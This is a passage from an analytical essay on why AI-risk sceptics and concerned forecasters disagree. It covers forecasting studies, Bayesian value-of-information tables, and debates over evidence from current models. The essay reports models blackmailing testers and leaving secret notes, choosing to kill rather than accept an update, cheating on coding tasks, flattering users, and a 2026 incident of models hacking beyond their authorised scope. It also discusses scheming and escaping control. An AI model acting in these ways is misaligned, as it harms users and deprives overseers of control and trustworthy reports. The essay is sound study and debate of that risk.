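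Members of the concerned group disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some would worry more because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner than they expected, while others would worry less because a yes would show that testers can catch dangerous abilities in time. One participant wrote that the two effects might cancel out.

### News that would drive them apart

Another question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, among them Christiano, Soares and Ngo, would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimated probability of catastrophe. This was the most informative question resolving by 2030 for the concerned group, but it had no informational value for the median sceptic.

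Riley put the risk at 30 per cent and gave the researchers a 20 per cent chance of changing their minds. If they did, Riley's estimate would fall to 15 per cent, and if they didn't, it would rise to about 34. Claire, a sceptic, put the risk at one in a billion and wouldn't revise that either way. Claire gave the researchers a 1 per cent chance of changing their minds. The pair's compromise forecast is about 5 per cent, so there will probably be no announcement and Riley will become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to increase this pair's disagreement by about 10 per cent.

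Both examples follow the same rule. An answer tends to narrow the gap when the concerned person thinks alarming news more likely than the sceptic does, and to widen it when the concerned person thinks reassuring news more likely. In the second case, the concerned person becomes more worried if the news doesn't come, while the sceptic wasn't counting on it. A question about American AI regulation is another example. The concerned group gave a 65 per cent chance that at least four of twelve proposed policies would be in force by 2030, and the sceptics gave 15 per cent. All the concerned participants would find such policies reassuring, so if the sceptics are right about Congress, the gap about extinction will grow.

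### Bets that would settle nothing

The two groups disagreed about many events before 2030, whereas participants in the 2022 tournament made similar short-range forecasts. The table gives each group's median forecast for each event and the median risk of catastrophe its members would estimate afterwards. Each median was taken separately, so the figures in a row come from different people and need not fit together exactly.

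| Event by 2030 | Concerned forecast | Sceptics' forecast | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The US economy grows by 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
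| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Three of the five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% |

The groups' forecasts differ most on compulsory testing, where a bet would have been easy to arrange. But the median person in either group would not change their estimate of the risk whatever happened. The winner would have shown a better grasp of American politics. In the first section's notation, each group thinks a equals b for this event, and their forecasts differ because they disagree about something other than the risk.

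Economic growth, the camps' most obvious bet and one that Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed at length, was no more useful. The median person in each group would learn nothing from whether American growth averaged 4 per cent, partly because the country managed that in the late 1990s without AI. Another question asked whether world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070. The concerned group gave probabilities from 15 to 75 per cent, and the sceptics from 0.1 to 11.2 per cent. Yet across both groups, ten people thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight a lower one, and four no change. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was on the way, others that people can control very capable AI.

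Rosenberg and colleagues also recalculated how much the sceptics would learn from each question if the concerned group's forecast of the event were right. The value of the evaluators' question to the median sceptic rose about 120-fold, moving it from eighth to second in the ranking. The sceptics would find a yes very informative, but they don't expect one. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a shift in rank like this marks an opportunity for a bet, since one side expects to be less surprised than the other side thinks it will be.

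### Four explanations tested together

The study set out to test four reasons why the disagreement persists, which overlap with the explanations in earlier sections.

The two groups seem to have understood each other's arguments, which is some evidence against the idea that they had never properly engaged or, as the incommensurability view holds, that they talked past each other. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides. The concerned group's account of the sceptics' case largely matched what the sceptics wrote, including that extinction needs many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for risk rests on theory. The sceptics' account of the concerned group's case matched on the difficulty of alignment, the speed of progress and the incentives to cut corners.

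However, the concerned group's list of arguments began with the claim that *survival* needs many things to go right, and the sceptics' summary of that group's case left this out, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed. The omission matters because the claim concerns whether survival or catastrophe is the outcome that needs explaining. Sceptics who had missed it could repeat most of the other side's points without seeing why they add up to a high estimate of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding than the ability to summarise. Still, participants spent a median of 80 hours, far more than most critics in either camp have spent on the other side's case, and the sceptics' estimates barely changed.

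The groups' short-term expectations differed, but any single question due by 2030 accounted for only perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the disagreement. When participants assumed that evaluators had found all three dangerous abilities, the median concerned participant still put the risk at 25 per cent and the median sceptic at 1 per cent. Those figures would have matched if the groups had differed only about how likely the event was, so they also disagree about a and b.

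The two groups' long-term expectations differed much more in timing than in direction. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields of mental work. Asked when AI would have as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people and slow progress in robotics. They also saw a 20 per cent chance that powerful AI would exist but not be widely used.

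The groups came closer on a list of six bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being caused by AI or by people using it.

| When one of the six outcomes occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

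This fits different capability regimes, since sceptics place the dangerous period centuries later, and nothing that happens by 2030 is much evidence about the 2300s. But the groups' similar totals are made up of different outcomes. If we add up the medians for each outcome before 2100, a rough method, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's total and less than 1 per cent of the sceptics'. The sceptics were mostly thinking of a miserable world in which people survive, such as a surveillance state.

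The last explanation was that the groups have different worldviews, which in this report's terms means different priors and standards of evidence. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

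A participant from the concerned group described the result as two styles of reasoning, one that treats success as the default and one that treats failure as the default. If five things must go wrong for humanity to die out, each with an even chance, the risk is about 3 per cent. If five things must go right for humanity to survive, at the same odds, the risk is about 97 per cent. The estimates differ only because of which outcome is assumed to need a chain of events. No event before 2030 would show which starting point is right.

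Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group was more willing to rely on arguments with several theoretical steps. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about what that means. One said we would need to know whether these people reason the same way about other subjects, because if they do it only for AI, they may be making an exception for a favourite idea. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, whatever style of reasoning they prefer, while their opponents can point to the historical record. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade forecasters with good records is strong evidence against such an argument. The study can't show which of these readers is right, because it covered only AI.

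Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. Apart from the 2070 growth question, the most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Someone who hears that people he respects have changed their minds can infer that they saw something convincing, so neither group was necessarily planning to follow the crowd. A sceptic who thinks alignment researchers reason badly can't infer that from a change in their views, so the same news would be evidence only to the concerned group.

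### Questions from interviews

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a second study by the same institute, examined whether a better method would produce better questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each named events that were at least 10 per cent likely, in some cases only if an earlier event had happened, and that would greatly change their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them.

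Eight skilled forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, then rated the questions by how much each answer would change their own beliefs. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, the average ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

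| Question | Share of the maximum value of information |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or movement by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Deep-learning revenue | 1.68% |
| Best platform question: whether a programme to align superintelligence succeeds | 0.28% |
| Whether AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | 0.27% |
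| Whether governments restrict computing power | 0.13% |

The second question is worded precisely enough that people with quite different ideas of what AI "wants" could agree that it had resolved as yes. It would do so if, for example, AI systems in some country froze the assets of at least 1 per cent of the population for over a year, or kept at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

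The platform questions are popular because the events matter in themselves, and nobody chose them to test a theory about extinction. About half were about faster AI progress and only 7 per cent about harm done by AI, compared with 36 and 20 per cent of the interview questions. Someone looking for a bet between the camps on such a site would mostly have found questions about the speed of progress, the subject of most recorded bets too. Useful bets may therefore be scarce partly because people looked for them on these sites.

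This helps only up to a point. The ninefold gain still leaves a small number, and the best question due by 2030 had less than 4 per cent of an oracle's value. The ratings also came from relatively sceptical superforecasters, so they measure what would inform one side, not what would bring the two sides together. The experts put more weight on whether anyone had succeeded in aligning advanced AI, while the superforecasters cared more about concrete harm, as in the other study.

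### Whether a strong question could exist

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to find better questions than it did. It suggests this may be because two people who knew of a question whose answer would settle most of their dispute would probably disagree less already.

This is too strong as a logical claim. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the risk at 1 and 40 per cent. Both would go to 90 per cent if AI caused explosive growth by 2030 and to less than 1 per cent if it didn't, but the first gives that growth a 1 per cent chance and the second gives it 44 per cent. Learning whether the growth had happened would remove over 99 per cent of their disagreement, and they could consistently hold these views until then. The claim is more convincing if it is about which disagreements last. Two such people would soon notice that their disagreement depended on one forecast, and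 would argue about that forecast or bet on it. The disputes that survive years of discussion are likely to be the ones with no such question.

The averaging rule also limits how far sceptics can expect to move, however good the list of questions. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that they will ever put it above 1 per cent. The worst news on the list (two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first) would raise the median sceptic's estimate only to 1.3 per cent.

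All this depends on how people say they would react to events that haven't happened, and there is little evidence that such statements are accurate. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two AI disasters, their median answer was that a yes would raise their estimate to 37 per cent. After about an hour's work, the median was 17 per cent, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90. The researchers threw out thirteen forecasts, 2 per cent of the total, because they contradicted each other. They used people's other answers to calculate what they would believe if an event didn't happen, instead of asking them directly.

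The two groups may also have pictured different events when they read the same words. When asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system that defies a government, while a sceptic may imagine a case that only technically counts. Their answers would then differ even if both groups would react the same way to any particular incident.

With eleven people on each side, the rankings are fragile. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly redrew their samples at random, a few of the concerned group's top questions kept their ranks, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise. The organisers had also chosen people who disagreed strongly and were willing to collaborate, so these figures may not hold for people who write books and manifestos.

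Participants also judged each question separately, and nobody asked what they would think if three or four of these events happened. Several surprises together could move people further than any one of them, though by less than the sum of their separate effects, since the events are probably correlated, as benchmark results are.

The participants' behaviour gives the best reason to doubt the 5 per cent figure. Concerned forecasters often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but when officials began to talk seriously about AI that spring, several of them lowered their estimates a good deal. The gap between the groups' medians shrank by about five points in eight weeks, though the best question on the list was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by about one point by the end of 2030. Events may change people's minds more than they can predict. If so,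 a prediction that separates the camps might exist even though neither side can name it.

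## Does the behaviour of today's models count as evidence about stronger ones?

The forecasters in those studies had to imagine how they would react to events. AI companies have since reported blackmail, cheating and flattery by their own models. People in both camps have written about what these incidents mean, and they rarely dispute what happened.

### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares collected six cases in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An early version of Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in tests and left itself secret notes. In an invented scenario, nine out of ten models chose to kill a person, or acted out that choice, rather than accept an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, and one user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated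 where it was harder to spot. The other cases are the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and chatbots that fed users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares count all six as evidence for "alien drives", which coincide with helpfulness in ordinary conditions and diverge from it in unusual ones, and against the view that AIs are easy to make nice.

Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is recognisably human, since Hitler was a person and people blackmail, cheat and flatter. They think the list supports "human drives" instead.

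These claims compare alien drives with different rivals, and both can be true. The invented probabilities below satisfy each of them.

| Observation | If drives are alien | If drives are human-like, faults included | If training makes AIs dependably nice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in tests | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Feeding users' delusions | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

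Every row favours alien drives over dependable niceness, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, by at least 4 to 1. Every row also slightly favours human-like drives over alien ones, which supports Barnett and colleagues. If the three theories started out equally probable and the observations were independent, human-like drives would end at about 61 per cent, alien drives at 39 and dependable niceness below 1. But Barnett and colleagues don't defend dependable niceness, because they accept that models sometimes behave harmfully and say only that this is rare.

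Yudkowsky and Soares give stranger examples in the same supplement. Models left to talk to each other drift into gibberish, GPT-5 writes bad prose that other models praise, and a model playing Minecraft kept walling players into a small box to protect them. S.K., a forum user who annotated the Mechanize essay line by line, adds GPT-4o's fascination with spirals. Barnett and colleagues reply that models act strangely when people feed them hostile prompts, and that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to operate in an environment full of them. That reply covers jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules, but the gibberish and the Minecraft box appeared without them. These examples are better evidence of alien drives than the blackmail is.

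Knowing whether AIs have alien or human drives still wouldn't settle how dangerous they are. S.K. points out that if AIs had human drives, aligning them might be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis. A commenter under a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues called the alien-preferences argument a red herring, because a single superintelligent human would be dangerous too.

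The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that alien drives would lead to catastrophe only if they made an AI seek power in situations it actually meets. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, which suggests that they recognise cats by inhuman means, yet they classify new photographs reliably enough to be useful. Carlsmith takes the risk from AI seriously but is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks their book mostly shows that an AI's good behaviour won't extend perfectly to every situation, which is a much weaker claim.

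Anthropic has since offered another explanation of the blackmail. It mainly blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on surviving, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). On this account, the model copied a character that people had invented, so changing the stories a model is trained on should change how often it resorts to blackmail.

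### Why both camps can say they expected it

The next table again uses H, the extinction hypothesis, to which the pessimist gives 90 per cent and the sceptic 10. The probabilities are invented to match what each side says about the evidence.

| Observation | Pessimist: if H is true / false | Sceptic: if H is true / false | Pessimist's forecast | Sceptic's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in tests | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.50 | 56% | 51% |
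| Cheating on coding tasks | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 87% | 90% |
| Feeding users' delusions | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.60 | 66% | 61% |
| Friendliness in ordinary use | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.50 / 0.98 | 94% | 93% |

As in the earlier example of a year of clean tests, the two people make nearly the same forecasts but disagree about what every observation shows. The pessimist expects blackmail because he thinks H is true, and the sceptic expects it because he thinks safe technologies also go through faulty early versions. When both camps say afterwards that an event is what they expected, they probably had little to bet on beforehand.

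For the three kinds of misbehaviour, sceptics and pessimists disagree about how a model would behave if H were false. Anthropic reported, for example, that extreme actions such as blackmail were rare in the released version of Opus 4 but more common than in its earlier models. A sceptic can cite the rarity as a sign that the problem was repaired, while a pessimist can cite the increase over earlier models. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* takes the sceptical view that we should expect such results from a safe model, because it may not know what its testers want. In an experiment on simulated insider trading, strong instructions to make the trade pushed the rate of misconduct close to 100 per cent, and strong instructions against it pushed the rate close to 0.

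Cheating is the weakest evidence, because researchers had seen programs exploit badly designed rewards long before language models. In one 1998 simulation, a program learning to ride a bicycle earned points for heading towards its goal and lost none for heading away, so it rode in circles. The commenter who cites this case thinks it also means MIRI deserves little credit for foreseeing such failures.

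The dispute about delusions is partly about wording. Asked in the abstract, ChatGPT says that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, and then it encourages them. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as early evidence that an AI can know what is good without acting on it, the distinction at issue in their dispute over Barnett's 2023 argument. S.K. mentions an August 2025 comparison in which Kimi K2 encouraged delusions least often. Its developers had trained it on checkable tasks and self-criticism rather than on pleasing people. That fits the claim by Barnett and colleagues that "you do get what you train for", if "what you train for" means what the training rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that you don't, but they mean what the developers intended. Each side is right in its own sense about ChatGPT, whose training rewarded flattery that OpenAI's published rules forbade.

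### What friendliness is worth

Most people who use a chatbot find it polite and useful. Yudkowsky and Soares call this weak evidence about the chatbot's goals, because its developers trained it until it sounded that way. They say that an AI playing a sea captain doesn't become one, and that many different goals could lead an AI to play a friendly assistant.

Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would discredit any kindness. Someone who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be trying to poison everyone, and most conceivable motives for sharing cookies aren't generous. They say the poisoning theory is still implausible without specific evidence of malice.

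A colleague who brings cookies is unlikely to be a poisoner, but only because poisoners are extremely rare. Suppose that one colleague in a million plans to poison the office, and that such a person would bring cookies on a given day with probability 0.5, compared with 0.02 for an ordinary colleague. The cookies then raise the odds of poison from one in a million to about one in 40,000. People know from long experience of other people that poisoners are rare, but nobody has comparable experience of powerful AIs. The example therefore supports the pessimists' point about likelihoods, while Barnett and colleagues rely on a low prior for hidden malice that the pessimists don't share.

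The pessimists' point has limits too, because friendliness produced by training can still be sincere. Barnett and colleagues note that people who grow up in a culture that condemns lending at interest come to condemn it sincerely. And training makes good behaviour uninformative only in conditions like those of the training. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the two theories make different predictions in edge cases, so good behaviour there has to count as evidence against alien drives.

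Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI often try to "have the evidence both ways", learning from bad behaviour in new situations but not from good behaviour. He allows that someone could treat neither as evidence and use the bad cases only as illustrations.

Counting a model's successes as well as its failures can reverse the conclusion. Suppose alien drives would make a model misbehave in half of all unusual situations, and dependable niceness in a tenth of them. Each failure multiplies the odds on alien drives by 5, and each success multiplies them by 0.56. If testers tried 20 independent situations and found six failures, the evidence would favour alien drives by about 4 to 1. If they tried 30 and found the same six, it would favour niceness by about 86 to 1. A list of six failures therefore means little without the number of attempts, which Yudkowsky and Soares seldom give, apart from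 the test of ten models. They say Claude appears so often because they think only Anthropic sets up the relevant tests. More testing would produce a longer list even if models were no worse.

A commenter under Carlsmith's essay defends Yudkowsky and Soares, saying that they hadn't expected bad cases so early and became hardly any more pessimistic when they appeared. On their models, the commenter argues, nice behaviour in new circumstances is weak evidence too. For instance, a system that cares only about reward would behave well for as long as it couldn't escape control. That position would be consistent, but then they can't also present the six cases as evidence that stands "in sharp contrast" with the view that AIs are easy to make nice, unless they only mean to persuade other people.

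*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement, argues that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't therefore 95 per cent nice. It is right that the frequency of good behaviour doesn't measure good will, but the frequency can still be evidence. A model that misbehaved half the time would surprise most sceptics, so one that rarely misbehaves should give their view some support.

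Some experiments suggest that different kinds of good behaviour go together in AI models. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* that an AI switches easily between personas, and that the important question is what selects the persona. Carlsmith is more interested in how the whole system behaves in practice, so he counts a model that reliably selects a good persona as behaving well. Yudkowsky and Soares think the machinery that does this could select a different persona once the model is stronger, and that nobody can yet read that machinery well enough to check.

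### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 several of the company's models acted outside their authorised scope during internal tests and broke into another company's systems.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, argued in *The Hugging Face Incident* that the incident was unsurprising, since models had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become expert hackers. He also claimed that *AI 2027* had predicted such behaviour, by arguing that training AIs to complete long tasks would give them goals based on success at the task. Many people had thought the old fear of single-minded machines was obsolete because chatbots learn to imitate a nice person, but *AI 2027* had argued that this was a temporary reprieve.

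That is a real forecast, and it concerned a mechanism as well as an outcome, but it doesn't help decide between the camps. Eight months before the incident, Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, and breaking rules to get a better score is a version of it. Neither forecast gave a date, a scale or a probability, so the incident fits both.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* collects reactions:

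- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and that the company had paused training. Alexander couldn't understand this, since Altman had read the literature on AI risk.
- Yudkowsky, in Alexander's paraphrase, usually responds to such news by saying that he has imagined it too often to be affected.
- Tyler Cowen, an economist, was reassured that the first case had done so little harm.
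- Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AIs, warned worried people not to claim that alignment training had failed, because he suspected that OpenAI hadn't given it to some of the models. Alexander replied that this was so far a guess.

Cowen and Alexander disagree about how likely a nearly harmless first AI incident would be if later ones were going to be catastrophic. Alexander compares Cowen to a patient who learns that he has cancer and is reassured because his first symptom is only a mild cough. If a nearly harmless first incident has a probability of 0.9 whether or not catastrophe is coming, Cowen learns nothing about the risk from it. If the probability is 0.5 when catastrophe is coming and 0.9 when it isn't, his odds on catastrophe should fall by 44 per cent. Doctors know that cancers grow because they have followed many of them, but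 nobody has followed a series of AI incidents to its end. Alexander's estimate of the likelihood therefore rests on his expectation that AI will keep improving and on what people know about the harm hackers can do.

Alexander reports only one change in a forecast, and it had a different cause. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. The letter made Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, more optimistic, and Alexander calculates that it raised his probability of human survival by a few percentage points. Alexander agreed with the change, while Soares thought the letter was too little, too late. The incident may have helped to produce the letter, but if so it made worried people more hopeful about governments rather than about AI.

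Others thought the incident was valuable mainly because outsiders heard about it. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* called the attack "highly fortunate", because it was the only reason anyone knew about severe failures inside OpenAI. That weakens Barnett and colleagues' 2025 argument that people rarely catch AIs plotting, because how often outsiders hear of misbehaviour depends on how hard companies look and how much they publish.

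### What would count against each side

Some recent statements are a little more specific than the levels of ability that Soares couldn't define, though most weren't offered as tests.

| Observation | Who treats it as evidence | Could someone judge it? | Would the camps forecast it differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People often catch AIs in ordinary use plotting to kill everyone | Barnett and colleagues, who say the pessimists' theory "would most naturally predict" it | Yes, if they agree what "often" means | Probably not, since pessimists expect weak AIs to behave |
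| A model goes rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal of its own | Carlsmith, who says nobody has seen a clear case | Partly, where testers can read its reasoning | Perhaps, though pessimists may expect it only in stronger models |
| An AI escapes its servers and acts to evade human control | Alexander, who borrows the definition from the writer Samuel Hammond | Yes, if the company reports it | Perhaps, but some sceptics would call it a fault to repair |

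Carlsmith comes closest to describing a test. He imagines a model whose unmonitored reasoning concludes that it is an alien among humans, that its favourite world would be worthless to them and that it should therefore scheme to take over. Models already show some of the awareness that scheming needs, so he finds it interesting to ask why they don't scheme yet, if we should expect them to later. But the absence of such reasoning needn't change the mind of a pessimist who expects a capable schemer not to write its plans down.

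Yudkowsky has also given a "decent chance", as quoted by S.K., that companies will get AI-induced psychosis under control, with patches that push the weirdness "further from view". Having predicted this, he would not count a fall in cases as reassuring evidence about stronger models. Barnett and colleagues would see the same fall as developers making a technology safe in the ordinary way.

This disagreement could become a bet. Suppose a company fixes a fault and the failure rate on its own tests drops from 10 per cent to 1. Independent testers then write 200 situations the company has never seen. If patches only hide the weirdness, the failure rate on the new situations might still be 8 per cent, or about 16 failures. If patches cure it, the rate might be 2 per cent, or about 4 failures. Chance would rarely make these two outcomes hard to tell apart. The bet would require keeping some tests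 for checking a model and never training on them, as Carlsmith recommends. Yudkowsky could object that "further from view" also means out of the testers' reach, but then his remark would be compatible with any result.

Two commenters under the repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay tried to agree on a bet. One, who puts the chance of extinction this century well below 1 per cent, offered to pay $1,000 immediately and get back $2,000, adjusted for the growth of world share prices, at the end of 2034 if AI hadn't made money irrelevant by then. The other thought this was roughly what they had in mind, but wanted a month or two to think about the numbers. Neither suggested betting on how models would behave in the meantime.

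### Which kind of dispute it is

A dispute about words should stop mattering once someone defines the terms. That is true of the dispute over "what you train for", and largely true of the one over "alien", since the danger doesn't depend on which label is right.

If the pessimists simply thought that today's models belong to a different capability regime, they would draw no conclusion from them in either direction. The commenter's account of Yudkowsky and Soares fits this view, as does Yudkowsky's calm about news like that of July. So does the two men's warning that lessons from present models may not transfer, because AIs might modify themselves or a new method might replace the current one. But Yudkowsky and Soares also offer the six cases as support for their theory, which they wouldn't do if they held only this view.

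In a dispute about likelihoods, both sides accept that something happened and say they expected it, but they draw opposite lessons from it. They have treated the blackmail, the ordinary friendliness and the small amount of harm in July this way, so this kind of dispute best describes most of the record.

The regime view still matters because it affects some of the likelihoods. The pessimist in the second table puts the probability of friendly behaviour at 0.94 even if H is true, because he thinks a dangerous AI would behave well while it was too weak to win. If he came to believe that dangerous drives usually show themselves early, his 0.94 would fall towards the sceptic's 0.5, and each friendly new model would then lower his confidence in H.
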